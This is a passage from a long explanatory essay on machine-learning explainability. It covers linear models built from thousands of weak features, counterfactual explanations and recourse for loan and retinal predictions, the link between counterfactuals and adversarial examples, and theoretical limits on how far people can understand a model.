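A low completeness score may just mean that the list omits familiar concepts or that the labels are too noisy, as the bird labels are. Researchers can easily check for both problems by asking more specialists to suggest concepts and by measuring the listed concepts more carefully. They should do so before claiming that a model relies on concepts people don't have.

If the score stays low, the model may be using a compact concept that nobody has named. Asking a language model to name it may not help, since Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small part of what such a model represents about a concept strongly influences what it says. But if someone isolates the concept, adding it to the list should raise the score sharply. The concept should also help another person or machine with the task, which would make it a concept under Schut and colleagues' definition.

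There may also be no further concept to name. If the model adds up many weak differences, each new item on the list will raise the score only a little. The measurements of Japanese schoolchildren's eyes fit this pattern, since few differed much between boys and girls but together they predicted sex fairly well. A long enough list might then come close to the model's performance.

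## Open models with thousands of weak features

A person can see a complete list of a model's named features and still not know the reason for its decision. Suppose a lender scores applicants by a weighted sum of 5,000 facts, such as how often someone buys petrol or pays a bill on a Friday, and publishes the full list with its weights. A rejected applicant could check the whole calculation and still not know why the lender rejected her.

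### A sum with nothing hidden

A feature's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by how far the applicant is from the average on that feature. If the 5,000 contributions are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 unit, their variances add, so the total score has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 70.7 units. An applicant two standard deviations below average therefore scores about 141 units below average.

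Her four largest adverse contributions will typically be 3 to 4 units each and total about 13.7, just under 10% of the gap. If the lender replaced all four with average values, she would still be 1.8 standard deviations below average. The gap is the difference between the roughly 2,065 units that count against her and the 1,924 that count in her favour.

The four largest contributions explain even less if every fact is a yes or no that adds or subtracts exactly 1 unit. She would then have about 2,571 facts against her and 2,429 in her favour. Any four adverse facts account for less than 3% of the gap between the two counts, and the lender has no basis for choosing one set of four over another. If the lender rejects the lowest-scoring 5% of applicants, reversing any 13 of the 2,571 adverse facts would get her accepted. Two letters could each truthfully name 13 such facts and have none in common.

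These results depend on the assumptions. If four features had 35 times the spread of the others, those four would account for about half of the gap on average, and naming them would be a reasonable explanation.

Even a weak correlation between contributions makes single features explain less of an applicant's score, but one underlying factor may then explain nearly all the variation in scores. Suppose every pair of contributions has a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice in any one pair. The variance of the total is then 5,000 + 5,000 × 4,999 × 0.01, and an applicant two standard deviations below average has a gap of about 1,010 units. Her four largest adverse contributions now supply only 1.4% of it. But if the correlation comes from one underlying factor, such as income, that factor accounts for 98% of the variation in scores.

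### Stepping through the model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input and weight makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether someone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

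The lender's model is decomposable if the facts are ordinary, and the training of a weighted sum is well understood. But it isn't simulatable, because the applicant would need almost 14 hours to work out her score at ten seconds per feature. Lipton denies that weighted sums are inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a small neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this definition of simulatability, limiting the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them.

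Even the meaning of a single weight depends on the model's other features. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. An applicant who reads only one line of the lender's list could easily misunderstand it.

### Genes, Likes and loans

Polygenic scores have the same form as the lender's model. They estimate a person's inherited tendency towards a disease or trait from thousands to millions of genetic variants. The calculation multiplies the number of copies of each variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2) by a small weight and adds up the results. The scores are open to inspection, but many of the variants in them have no intuitive meaning. Every variant has a catalogue name, but the name often gives only a position in the genome, and what the variant does may be unknown. People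 also tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant can receive a weight just because it is close to one that matters.

Facebook Likes are easier to understand because each refers to a page for something like a band, a shop or a slogan. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used 55,814 different Likes from 58,466 American volunteers, who had 170 each on average. They condensed the Likes into 100 components and predicted each trait from a weighted sum of those. The AUC was 0.93 for gender, 0.85 for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans and 0.60 for whether a person's parents had separated. Each component is a weighted combination of Likes, so condensing them shortened the calculation but did not make the predictions easier to explain.

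Some Likes were informative despite having no obvious connection to the trait they predicted, such as "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on weaker but more popular Likes, such as "Britney Spears".

Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to experience and lower for the other traits. Later results are similar. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis of digital traces that found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40. With correlations this low, many people who asked which Likes had revealed their personality would get an accurate explanation of a prediction that was wrong.

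Lenders can use similar data. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) lists credit scoring among the uses of behavioural records, which include payments, browsing histories and phone locations. Models built on such records can have thousands to millions of features, and the paper treats even plain weighted sums of that size as black boxes. Listing the largest weights explains little, because most people have none of those features. Someone who never liked "Curly Fries" learns nothing about their own score from its weight. This is awkward for lenders in the United States, who must by law give reasons for refusing credit.

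### Why a few features can still change the answer

Removing a few features can reverse a decision, even when thousands of features produced the score. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) imagined an advertiser targeting the 10% of users with the highest score for a trait. They counted how many Likes a targeted user would have to hide to drop out of that group. With a model like Kosinski and colleagues', the average was about 7 out of a few hundred.

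Changing so few features is enough because the score only has to cross the cut-off. In the lender example, with normally distributed contributions and a 5% rejection rate, setting the applicant's eight most adverse features to average values would get her accepted. Those eight account for only 18% of the gap between her score and the average, so they explain why she was rejected but not why her score was so low.

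The length of the list also depends on the type of model. Chen and colleagues found that users had to hide about 50 Likes with naive Bayes, which treats Likes as independent evidence once the trait is known. People who like one page about a subject often like several, and naive Bayes counts each as separate evidence. The list was seven times as long, although the predictions were only slightly less accurate.

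### What people do with visible weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's weights helps people predict its outputs and notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some used a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area) and others used one with eight. The weights were visible to only some participants, while the rest saw just the prediction. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so any difference in behaviour came almost entirely from the presentation.

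The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were worst, behind even those who saw no weights. The second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

Seeing a simple model's weights did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people with any of the models were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been even more accurate if they had accepted the model's predictions unchanged.

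The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted those who saw them from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 participants, the difference returned but essentially vanished when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

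These experiments covered only one kind of task, and results may differ on others. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models. But if eight visible weights can make a model harder to predict, publishing 5,000 is unlikely to help an applicant. A regulator or researcher could still use a computer to search them for forbidden features.

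### When a small model is just as good

The simplest remedy is to use fewer features. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that engineers should design models for high-stakes decisions to be understandable from the start. She adds that explaining black boxes afterwards tends to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that such decisions ever require a black box.

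There is good evidence that simple models are about as accurate as complex ones on tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. The two-feature apartment model was nearly as accurate as the eight-feature one. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several models on a German credit dataset with 20 features. Logistic regression with a penalty that pushes weights to zero had an AUC of 0.77, the same as a small neural network, and a large collection of decision trees reached 0.78.

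The argument is weaker when useful information is spread across many features. Ramon and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 behavioural datasets in which many features contributed to the predictions, and other work in which models with fewer features predicted less well. Medical images are another difficult case, since the seven-variable formula for telling a patient's sex from the retina performed far worse than the best network. A better small formula may exist, but nobody has found one that performs nearly as well as the network.

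Sun and colleagues, including Rudin, offer a compromise. They accept a large model but look for short explanations of its individual decisions. They measure an explanation's length by counting how many of a person's features must change to typical values before the decision changes. On the German credit data, the average count was below two for every model tested, even those that used all 20 features. On another credit dataset, the average was about four. They suggest retraining models whose explanations are too long.

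However, a low count doesn't guarantee a good explanation when the features are weak. The yes-or-no version of the lender's model also has an enormous number of short lists that would reverse the decision, and none is better than the rest. The reason a person receives also depends partly on the typical values the method compares them with. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, obtained shorter explanations by letting this reference point vary.

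### Grouping features under headings

A lender could also sort the 5,000 features under ten headings, such as "spending habits", and report a subtotal for each. If each heading covers 500 independent features, the worst heading for the applicant two standard deviations below average would typically account for about 48 of the 141 units, or 34%. If that heading were spending habits, the lender could tell the applicant that the decision was "mainly your spending habits", which would sound like a real reason.

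But the lender would get the same 34% by sorting the features alphabetically. With ten large groups, one will nearly always look much worse than the others by chance. About 225 units in the worst group would count against the applicant and 176 in her favour, so she could not learn from the group's heading which habits the lender disliked.

A heading gives a real reason if the features under it vary together and move the score in the same direction. The applicant can then use a few of those features to estimate what the others contribute. If "spending habits" stood for running out of money before payday, she could recognise this in her own records, dispute it if it was wrong, and predict how the lender would judge someone else in the same position.

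Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) tested groups in this way in a study of privacy, *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*. They used 115,326 Likes and had software form 50 groups of pages that tended to appeal to the same people. They removed a random half of each user's Likes, hid enough of the rest to stop a prediction, and then restored the removed Likes to imitate the passing of time.

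One user's score for being a Republican fell from 0.161 to 0.140, just below the cut-off of 0.148, when they hid "Conservative" and the restaurant chain "Chick-fil-A". After their other Likes came back, the model classed them as a Republican again. They stayed below the cut-off when they also hid every page in the two groups those pages belonged to, which were mainly about right-wing politics and Christianity. Among all users the model had classed as male, hiding single Likes still worked for 21.5% once their Likes had doubled, while hiding whole groups worked for 86.6%.

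Hiding the software's groups of Likes protected people better than hiding Facebook's own categories, such as "Public Figure". Hiding a group removes more Likes, which would help by itself, but the categories removed even more on average. This is good evidence that the groups captured something the model relied on and the categories did not. Even the best groups have surprising members, so someone told that an interest in Christianity had counted might not realize that this included liking a restaurant chain.

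Ramon and colleagues likewise found that rules based on groups of features imitated a model more closely than rules based on single features. They say a good group should preserve the information the model uses and mean something to people, but they did not test whether people found the groups meaningful.

In spending data, the same heading can also cover different reasons for different people. Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI to Gain Insight into Big Five Personality Predictions*, found that the reasons for a classification reflected each person's spending pattern. The predictions may also be too weak to act on, even with a heading to explain them. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?* reports a correlation of only 0.15 for personality, based on two million records from 2,193 account holders.

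### Familiar parts and unfamiliar concepts

Everyone knows what each feature in the lender's model means, so the model contains no concept that people lack, and a new word or a better translation wouldn't help. The difficulty is that the applicant can't hold thousands of small contributions in mind.

The difference shows in what people gain from learning one more item. Suppose someone knows only some of the 5,000 features and uses them to guess which of two random applicants has the higher score. With independent contributions of equal spread, the chance of guessing correctly is

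1/2 + arcsin(√(k / 5,000)) / π

where k is the number of features the person knows.

| Features known | Chance of picking the higher score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 64.8% |
| 2,500 | 75.0% |
| 4,500 | 89.8% |

No single lesson makes much difference, whereas one simple feature was enough for the novice chick sexers.

A model built from familiar parts can still contain an unfamiliar concept. Thousands of ordinary features may shift predictions in the same direction because of a common factor that nobody has recognised. That factor would be a machine-only concept, even though each feature it affects is an everyday fact. If software produced a group of Likes that strongly affected predictions but that nobody could label, researchers could show people some pages from the group and ask them to pick out others that belong. People who learned to do this reliably would have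 begun to grasp the concept before anyone had named it.

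## Counterfactual explanations when the deciding feature cannot be seen or changed

A rejected loan applicant may care less about how the lender's model works than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one to everyone who receives an automated decision. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. They hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

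### Finding the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues search for altered data x′ that

minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y′ is the score she needs, and d is the distance between the real and the altered data. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the needed score. To calculate d, they divide the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies between people, and add up the results.

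Suppose a lender gives two points for every £1,000 of income and five for every year in the current job, and lends to anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant with £30,000 and two years in her job has 60 + 10 = 70. She could make up the missing 30 points with another £15,000 of income or another six years in the job. If income typically varies by £10,000 and time in a job by three years, dividing each change by its typical variation gives distances of 15/10 = 1.5 and 6/3 = 2. The extra income is the nearer change, so she learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

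If λ is too small, the search won't find this answer. With λ at 0.001, the penalty for changing nothing is 0.001 × 30² = 0.9, which is less than 1.5. The search therefore raises λ until the altered data's score is close enough to the needed score.

The choice of distance strongly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam marks. They then searched for the smallest changes to each student's features that would produce an average prediction. With a distance that ignored the features' different scales, one answer included an impossible earlier grade average of −1.6. With the distance described above, the answers changed only the exam mark and, for Black students, race. For one Black student, the answer raised the exam mark from 28 to 33.5 and changed the student's race to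 white.

### From named inputs to pixels

This method seems to avoid the problem of missing concepts. The law school network has 941 weights, but the explanations mention only exam marks and race. Even if a lender's network contained a concept that nobody has thought of, the applicant could still understand that she needed a higher income. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that this kind of reasoning comes naturally to people, since children learn it sometime between the ages of five and twelve.

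But the explanation is easy to understand only because people had named the inputs before training began. The inputs to a retinal model are pixel values, and the most similar photograph that gets a different result may differ from the original only slightly, across thousands of pixels. A list of those differences would be a correct counterfactual, but a patient could not act on it.

Small changes to many pixels can have a large combined effect. Suppose a model multiplies the brightness of each of 100,000 pixels by either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and outputs "male" if the total is above zero and "female" otherwise. For one photograph, the total is 50. Changing every pixel by one step on the usual 0–255 scale, in whichever direction lowers the total, reduces it by 100, to −50. The output is now "female", though nobody could see a difference between the two pictures.

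An adversarial example is an input altered in this way to make a model go wrong. Wachter and colleagues describe the standard method for finding one as a search for "a counterfactual by a different name". They caution that counterfactuals for images need more research before anyone can rely on them as explanations. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods for producing counterfactuals and adversarial examples are mathematically equivalent.

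An image generator can keep the altered picture realistic, as it did for Ludwig and Mullainathan's mug shots. The search is then limited to pictures the generator can produce, so the smallest change it finds may be larger than the smallest one that changes the model's judgment.

### Imperceptible features that really predict

It would be comforting if adversarial examples were just mistakes, because then the invisible features would not be part of any good judgment. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence against this. They treat a feature as a function f that gives each input a number, and write the correct label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

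average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

and robustly useful if

average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

where δ is any permitted small change to the input. Suppose a faint texture has an average y × f(x) of 0.3, but an imperceptible change can lower it by 1 in any picture. The second average is then −0.7, so the texture is useful but not robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in ordinary photographs by building a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong to a person. For example, they altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

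| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with every picture in a category given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. Traces of visible features might explain some of the accuracy in the second row, but not in the third, where the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong label. A network that relied on them would have done badly on the test, so this network must have learned something from the imperceptible alterations that also holds for real cats and dogs.

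Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models use features people cannot see, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. This is a serious problem for counterfactual explanations, because the change that would have altered the decision can be invisible.

The experiments used everyday photographs, so they do not establish that retinal models rely on features of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues also mention adversarial examples that another researcher built without using predictive features, so adversarial examples may have more than one cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network packs more features into its internal numbers than it can keep separate. People can also sometimes recognize what the machine responds to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle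 of Induction* (2020) describes a test in which people chose the label they thought a computer had given each adversarial image, and they did well above chance on most of the images.

Engineers can also discourage a network from using fragile features by training it on pictures altered to fool it. Ilyas and colleagues show that this can, but need not, reduce accuracy. Someone could train a retinal model this way and measure how much its AUC for predicting sex drops. A large drop would suggest that much of the signal lies in features too faint for a patient to see when comparing two photographs side by side.

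### Telling an explanation from a trick

If the same search produces both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, people need a way to tell them apart. Freiesleben (2020) proposes two differences in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example must make the model give a wrong answer, while the model's answer to a counterfactual can be right or wrong. A counterfactual must be the nearest input that gets a different result, but an adversarial example only has to be near enough for the attacker's purpose.

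His argument for the first difference considers a model that never makes a mistake. It still has counterfactuals, since some picture of a 9 is the nearest one to a given picture of a 3. But it has no adversarial examples, because those are inputs that a model gets wrong. So the two can't be the same thing, even if the same search often finds both.

Irrelevant changes in a counterfactual explanation can mislead the person who receives it. Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application and shows her a similar application that succeeded, with a higher income and "male" in place of "female". Even if the higher income alone would have been enough, she would reasonably suspect discrimination. Requiring the bank to show the nearest successful alternative avoids this problem, because that alternative would change only her income.

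Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual becomes an explanation only when someone presents it in a form people can understand. By this standard, a list of 100,000 pixel changes is a counterfactual but not an explanation.

The test for a wrong answer is hard to apply to judgments that rely on concepts humans don't possess. Anyone can see that a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. But suppose software alters a photograph of a woman's retina imperceptibly, and the model's answer changes to "male". Ophthalmologists without training for the task do no better than chance even on unaltered photographs, so they can't judge whether the alteration added something typical of men's eyes or the model made a mistake. Freiesleben acknowledges that the correct label may be unknown or may not exist. He suggests that a causal model could settle such cases by showing whether the alteration affected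 anything relevant, but warns that causal models are extremely hard to obtain and may not suit pixels.

### True explanations that leave nothing to do

A feature can also be visible but impossible to change, such as a person's age, ancestry or the pattern of veins in their eyes. A hypothetical retinal case shows how such a feature differs from a hidden one.

A hypothetical model classes a patient as high-risk if her score is above 100. The score is her age in years, plus half the angle in degrees between two veins, plus a value for a faint pattern of brightness across the photograph. A patient aged 62 with an angle of 84 degrees and a pattern value of 6 scores 62 + 42 + 6 = 110. Any change that lowers the score by at least 10 points would reverse the result.

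| Case | A change that would reverse the result | Can the person recognise it? | Can the person make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: income | £15,000 more a year | Yes | Possibly |
| Retina: age | Being ten years younger | Yes | No |
| Retina: vein angle | 20 degrees narrower | Yes, with a measuring tool | No |
| Retina: brightness pattern | Every pixel less than 1% lighter or darker | No | Only by altering the photograph |

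The explanation about age is true and easy to understand, but it offers no recourse, meaning a change the person could make to get a better decision. The same would apply to a genetic score, since a person can't replace an inherited variant.

The brightness pattern is the strangest of the four because someone could change it in a minute with photo-editing software, which would lower the score but leave the patient's arteries unchanged. Freiesleben distinguishes changes that affect only the model's prediction from changes that affect the outcome being predicted. His example of the first kind is an applicant who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has.

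When a person cannot change any of the conditions behind a result, a counterfactual explanation is effectively the same as an ordinary statement of causes. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared the two in six scenes from a smart home or similar environment, with 17 participants. In a scene where the person could not change any of the relevant conditions, the explanations differed only in wording. Likewise, a patient learns much the same from "If you had been 52, your result would have been different" as from "your result is partly due to your age".

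Features that a person cannot change create a further problem if the explanation leaves them out. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a search for the easiest change may conceal that a decision depended largely on race. The applicant would then believe that the outcome had been under her control. Wachter and colleagues also accept that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that it didn't.

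### Turning a change into an action

Researchers have tried to make counterfactuals more useful by limiting the search. Freiesleben describes a method by Ustun and colleagues that allows only changes to features a person can act on. With the lender's model, this would rule out advice to be younger. It would leave only tampering for the invented retinal model, so the patient should be told that they have no recourse.

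One of Barocas and colleagues' main objections is that even features people can act on do not change one at a time. They illustrate this with income and time in a job, the two features in the loan example above. If that applicant takes a new job that pays £45,000, she has the income the bank asked for, but her time in the job goes back to zero. She then has 90 points, and the bank rejects her again. She would have needed £50,000 in the new job. If she instead stays in her current job for three more years, she needs only £37,500.

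Karimi and colleagues address this by searching for the smallest action instead of the smallest change in the data. They use a causal model to work out everything the action would affect, so "take a new job" would change both income and time in the job. This answers the objection well if somebody knows the causes. A causal model of careers is hard to build, and one for the brightness pattern would be harder, because researchers would have to know what makes a retina lighter or darker in a way that nobody has identified.

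Barocas and colleagues also object to the way these methods compare features. Suppose a second lender uses the same scoring rule, but time in a job typically varies by five years among its customers instead of three. Another six years in the job is then a distance of 6/5 = 1.2, less than the 1.5 for extra income. The second lender would tell the same applicant that she should have stayed in her job longer, but neither lender's answer depends on which change is easier for her.

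Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. In a pilot study of 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. The researchers then modeled how 41 people chose when facing realistic credit applications, and the model predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy. So a lender could probably choose better counterfactuals than it would by using a purely statistical distance, but it would need to know what each applicant finds difficult.

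This leads to what Barocas and colleagues call an autonomy paradox. To give advice that suits an applicant's life, the lender would have to know about her health, family and plans, and collecting that information would seriously invade her privacy. The usual reply is to offer several different counterfactuals and let her choose. Barocas and colleagues agree that this lets her use what she knows about herself, but a lender that offers enough counterfactuals eventually reveals its model, which it may not want to do. The lender also decides which counterfactuals to offer. If it can set different interest rates, it might show her how to qualify for the loan that makes it the most money.

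### When the model changes

Following advice takes time, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose the applicant stays in her job and reaches £45,000 after a year. She now has 90 + 15 = 105 points, but the lender has raised the pass mark to 110, so she still has no loan even though she did what the explanation suggested.

Advice can stop working because people follow it. If many applicants raise their incomes because the bank told them to, but are no more reliable at repaying than before, a model retrained on data that includes them will give less weight to income. To prevent this, *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets the standard that the updated model must accept everyone the old model would have accepted after their change, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

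A common response is robust recourse, recommending a larger change so that the advice still works if the model shifts a little. The lender might tell the applicant that she needs £50,000 instead of £45,000. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that this puts the burden on the wrong person and widens existing disparities between groups. Developers updating a model can often choose among several candidates, and the paper proposes that they choose one that keeps earlier advice valid. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to go further and treat a counterfactual as a promise that binds the lender however the model changes.

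The promise is attractive for loans because it gives the applicant something definite to plan around, but it makes little sense for a medical prediction. A clinic that promises to class a patient as low-risk once she meets some condition still can't guarantee that she won't have a heart attack.

### What lay people gain from them

Recent experiments cast doubt on how much counterfactuals help people, even though they look easy to understand. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) asked people to estimate both the price of a house and the price an AI would predict. Some saw no explanation, some saw how important each feature was, and others saw counterfactuals that gave either a single changed value or a range of values. The experiment did not confirm earlier findings that single-value counterfactuals helped. The paper recommends more research on counterfactuals with ranges.

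A single counterfactual does little to help people predict what a model will do. The applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough knows one point where the decision changes for somebody like her. She doesn't know that a year in the job is worth as much as £2,500 of income, so she can't predict the result for a friend with a different career.

In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people who saw counterfactual explanations understood the AI's information less well than people who saw only its prediction. They also understood their explanation less well than people who saw one based on feature importance. Six participants, however, described the counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read. These results concern how clear the interface was, so they don't show whether people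 could have predicted the model's decisions.

*Show Me How* (2025) describes a proposal to add a language-model agent, since the software that generates counterfactuals has no information about the user's situation. The agent could ask the applicant whether she can change jobs before suggesting it. But the agent could not help the patient with the faint brightness pattern unless someone had first worked out what the pattern was.

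All these studies used features with ordinary names. If counterfactuals about houses and loans have mixed results, those about features people cannot see are unlikely to do better.

### Contesting a decision

Contesting a decision is a different task from getting a better one later. Huang and Grote say that a decision is contestable if the person affected has enough information to demand that the decision-maker revoke it. They doubt that counterfactuals usually provide enough information, because counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the calculation.

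Counterfactual explanations sometimes help people spot errors. If the applicant earns £46,000, being told she needed £45,000 immediately shows her that the bank has the wrong figure. But suppose the bank has her income right and has recorded two years in her job instead of nine. With the right figure, she would have had 60 + 45 = 105 points and got the loan. She would still be told that she needed £45,000, so she would try to earn more when she should have asked the bank to correct her record.

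Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The applicant could enter nine years, see the decision change, and realise that the bank must have something else on file. This would also help with fixed features. A patient could ask what the result would be for someone ten years younger and learn how much her age had counted.

A patient can't ask about a hidden feature she doesn't know exists, but she could still ask the clinic to photograph the same eye again. If the model gave the opposite result for the second photograph, she would have good grounds to object, even if nobody knew which feature was responsible. If it gave the same result, she would learn only that the model was consistent.

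### Which purposes survive

When a person can see the deciding feature but cannot change it, the explanation can still help her understand the decision, at least in part. Its most valuable use may be to help her contest the decision. If she learns that it depended on her race or age, she can check whether the record is right and ask whether the decision-maker was entitled to use that feature. She can change the result only if changing some other feature is enough to offset the fixed one.

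When the deciding feature is hidden, a counterfactual explanation fails at the first step, because the person can't recognise the change that would have mattered. She may be able to contest the result by showing that it is inconsistent or based on someone else's photograph, but a counterfactual does little to support either objection. She could have someone edit the picture to change the result, but that would make the result misleading and do nothing for her health.

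A hidden feature may become visible later. If researchers find that the brightness pattern reflects, say, the thickness of one layer of the retina, a clinic could measure the layer and tell the patient how thick hers is. Like the patient with the wide vein angle, she could then check the reason for the judgment but couldn't change the feature behind it.

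## Whether a lay explanation is possible in principle

A feature that is hidden today may become visible once somebody works out what to measure, but nothing guarantees that this will always happen. Someone who says that people could never understand a model's concept might mean any of four things:

1. No human being could grasp the concept.
2. Experts could grasp it, but lay people could not, whatever teaching they received.
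3. Anyone could grasp it, but only after long training.
4. People could grasp it, but could not put it into words.

If a concept takes years to learn, a patient can consult someone who has learned it, and a better teacher might shorten the training. If nobody can put the concept into words, she might still learn it from pictures well enough to anticipate or dispute the model's judgments. The claim about experts is easy to confuse with the claim about training, since most experts are people who have trained. The two claims differ only if some people could never learn the concept, even with an expert's training.

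### The limits of human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that a type of mind can be "cognitively closed" to a property, meaning that its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind is closed to the electron, for example, and McGinn saw no reason why human minds should be open to everything. He proposed that they are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

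This makes it plausible that some concepts are beyond all of us, but it doesn't help identify them. The comparison with monkeys may also be too pessimistic. People can't see electrons either, but they developed the concept through instruments, mathematics and several generations of written argument, none of which monkeys have. A retinal model could in theory have found a property we can't understand, but the differences researchers have identified so far, such as the angle between two veins, are ordinary.

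Working memory is a more familiar limit. Psychologists usually estimate that a person can hold about four to seven items in mind at once, too few for a judgment that depends on fifty interacting conditions. But what counts as one item depends on what the person already knows. A chess master sees a castled king, its rook and three pawns as one familiar arrangement, where a beginner sees five pieces. Since training lets people fit more into each item, working memory is a better argument for the claim that the concept takes long training to grasp than for the claim that no human could grasp it.

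Asvin G. imagines an AI system that proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 10,000 pages of Lean. A person could check any single step, but nobody could grasp the argument as a whole. The difficulty comes from the proof's length, and the proof need not contain any idea that humans could not understand.

### Why a shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere

One argument for a limit doesn't depend on psychology at all. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a rule *f* that gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a simpler rule *g* that tries to give the same outputs. The length of a rule is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that carries it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. The central result is:

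if K(g) < K(f), then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

An explanation shorter than the shortest exact description of a model must disagree with the model on at least one input. If it agreed on every input, it would itself be an exact description of the model, and it would be shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

The obvious reply is that a small error may not matter. Suppose a lender numbers its applicants from 1 to 1,000, and its model accepts the even numbers and rejects the odd ones, with seven exceptions. The explanation "it accepts even numbers" is wrong for only 0.7% of applicants. Each exception takes about 10 bits to identify, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so listing four of them adds about 40 bits and cuts the error to 0.3%. Rao defines two quantities that describe this trade-off for any model:

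ε(k) = the smallest error possible with an explanation of at most k bits

κ(δ) = the length of the shortest explanation with an error of at most δ

Allowing a longer explanation never increases the smallest possible error, and tolerating more error never increases the length required.

Someone relying on the explanation needs to know how many errors it makes and where they occur. Rao distinguishes the average error from the worst error on any single input. An explanation might match a model for 9,900 of 10,000 patients, but if all 100 mismatches fall among 200 patients with a rare condition, it is wrong for half of them. Whoever runs the model can check for this by comparing its outputs with the explanation's predictions in each group. A known error like this is acceptable for many purposes if the patient learns whether she belongs to a group where the explanation often fails.

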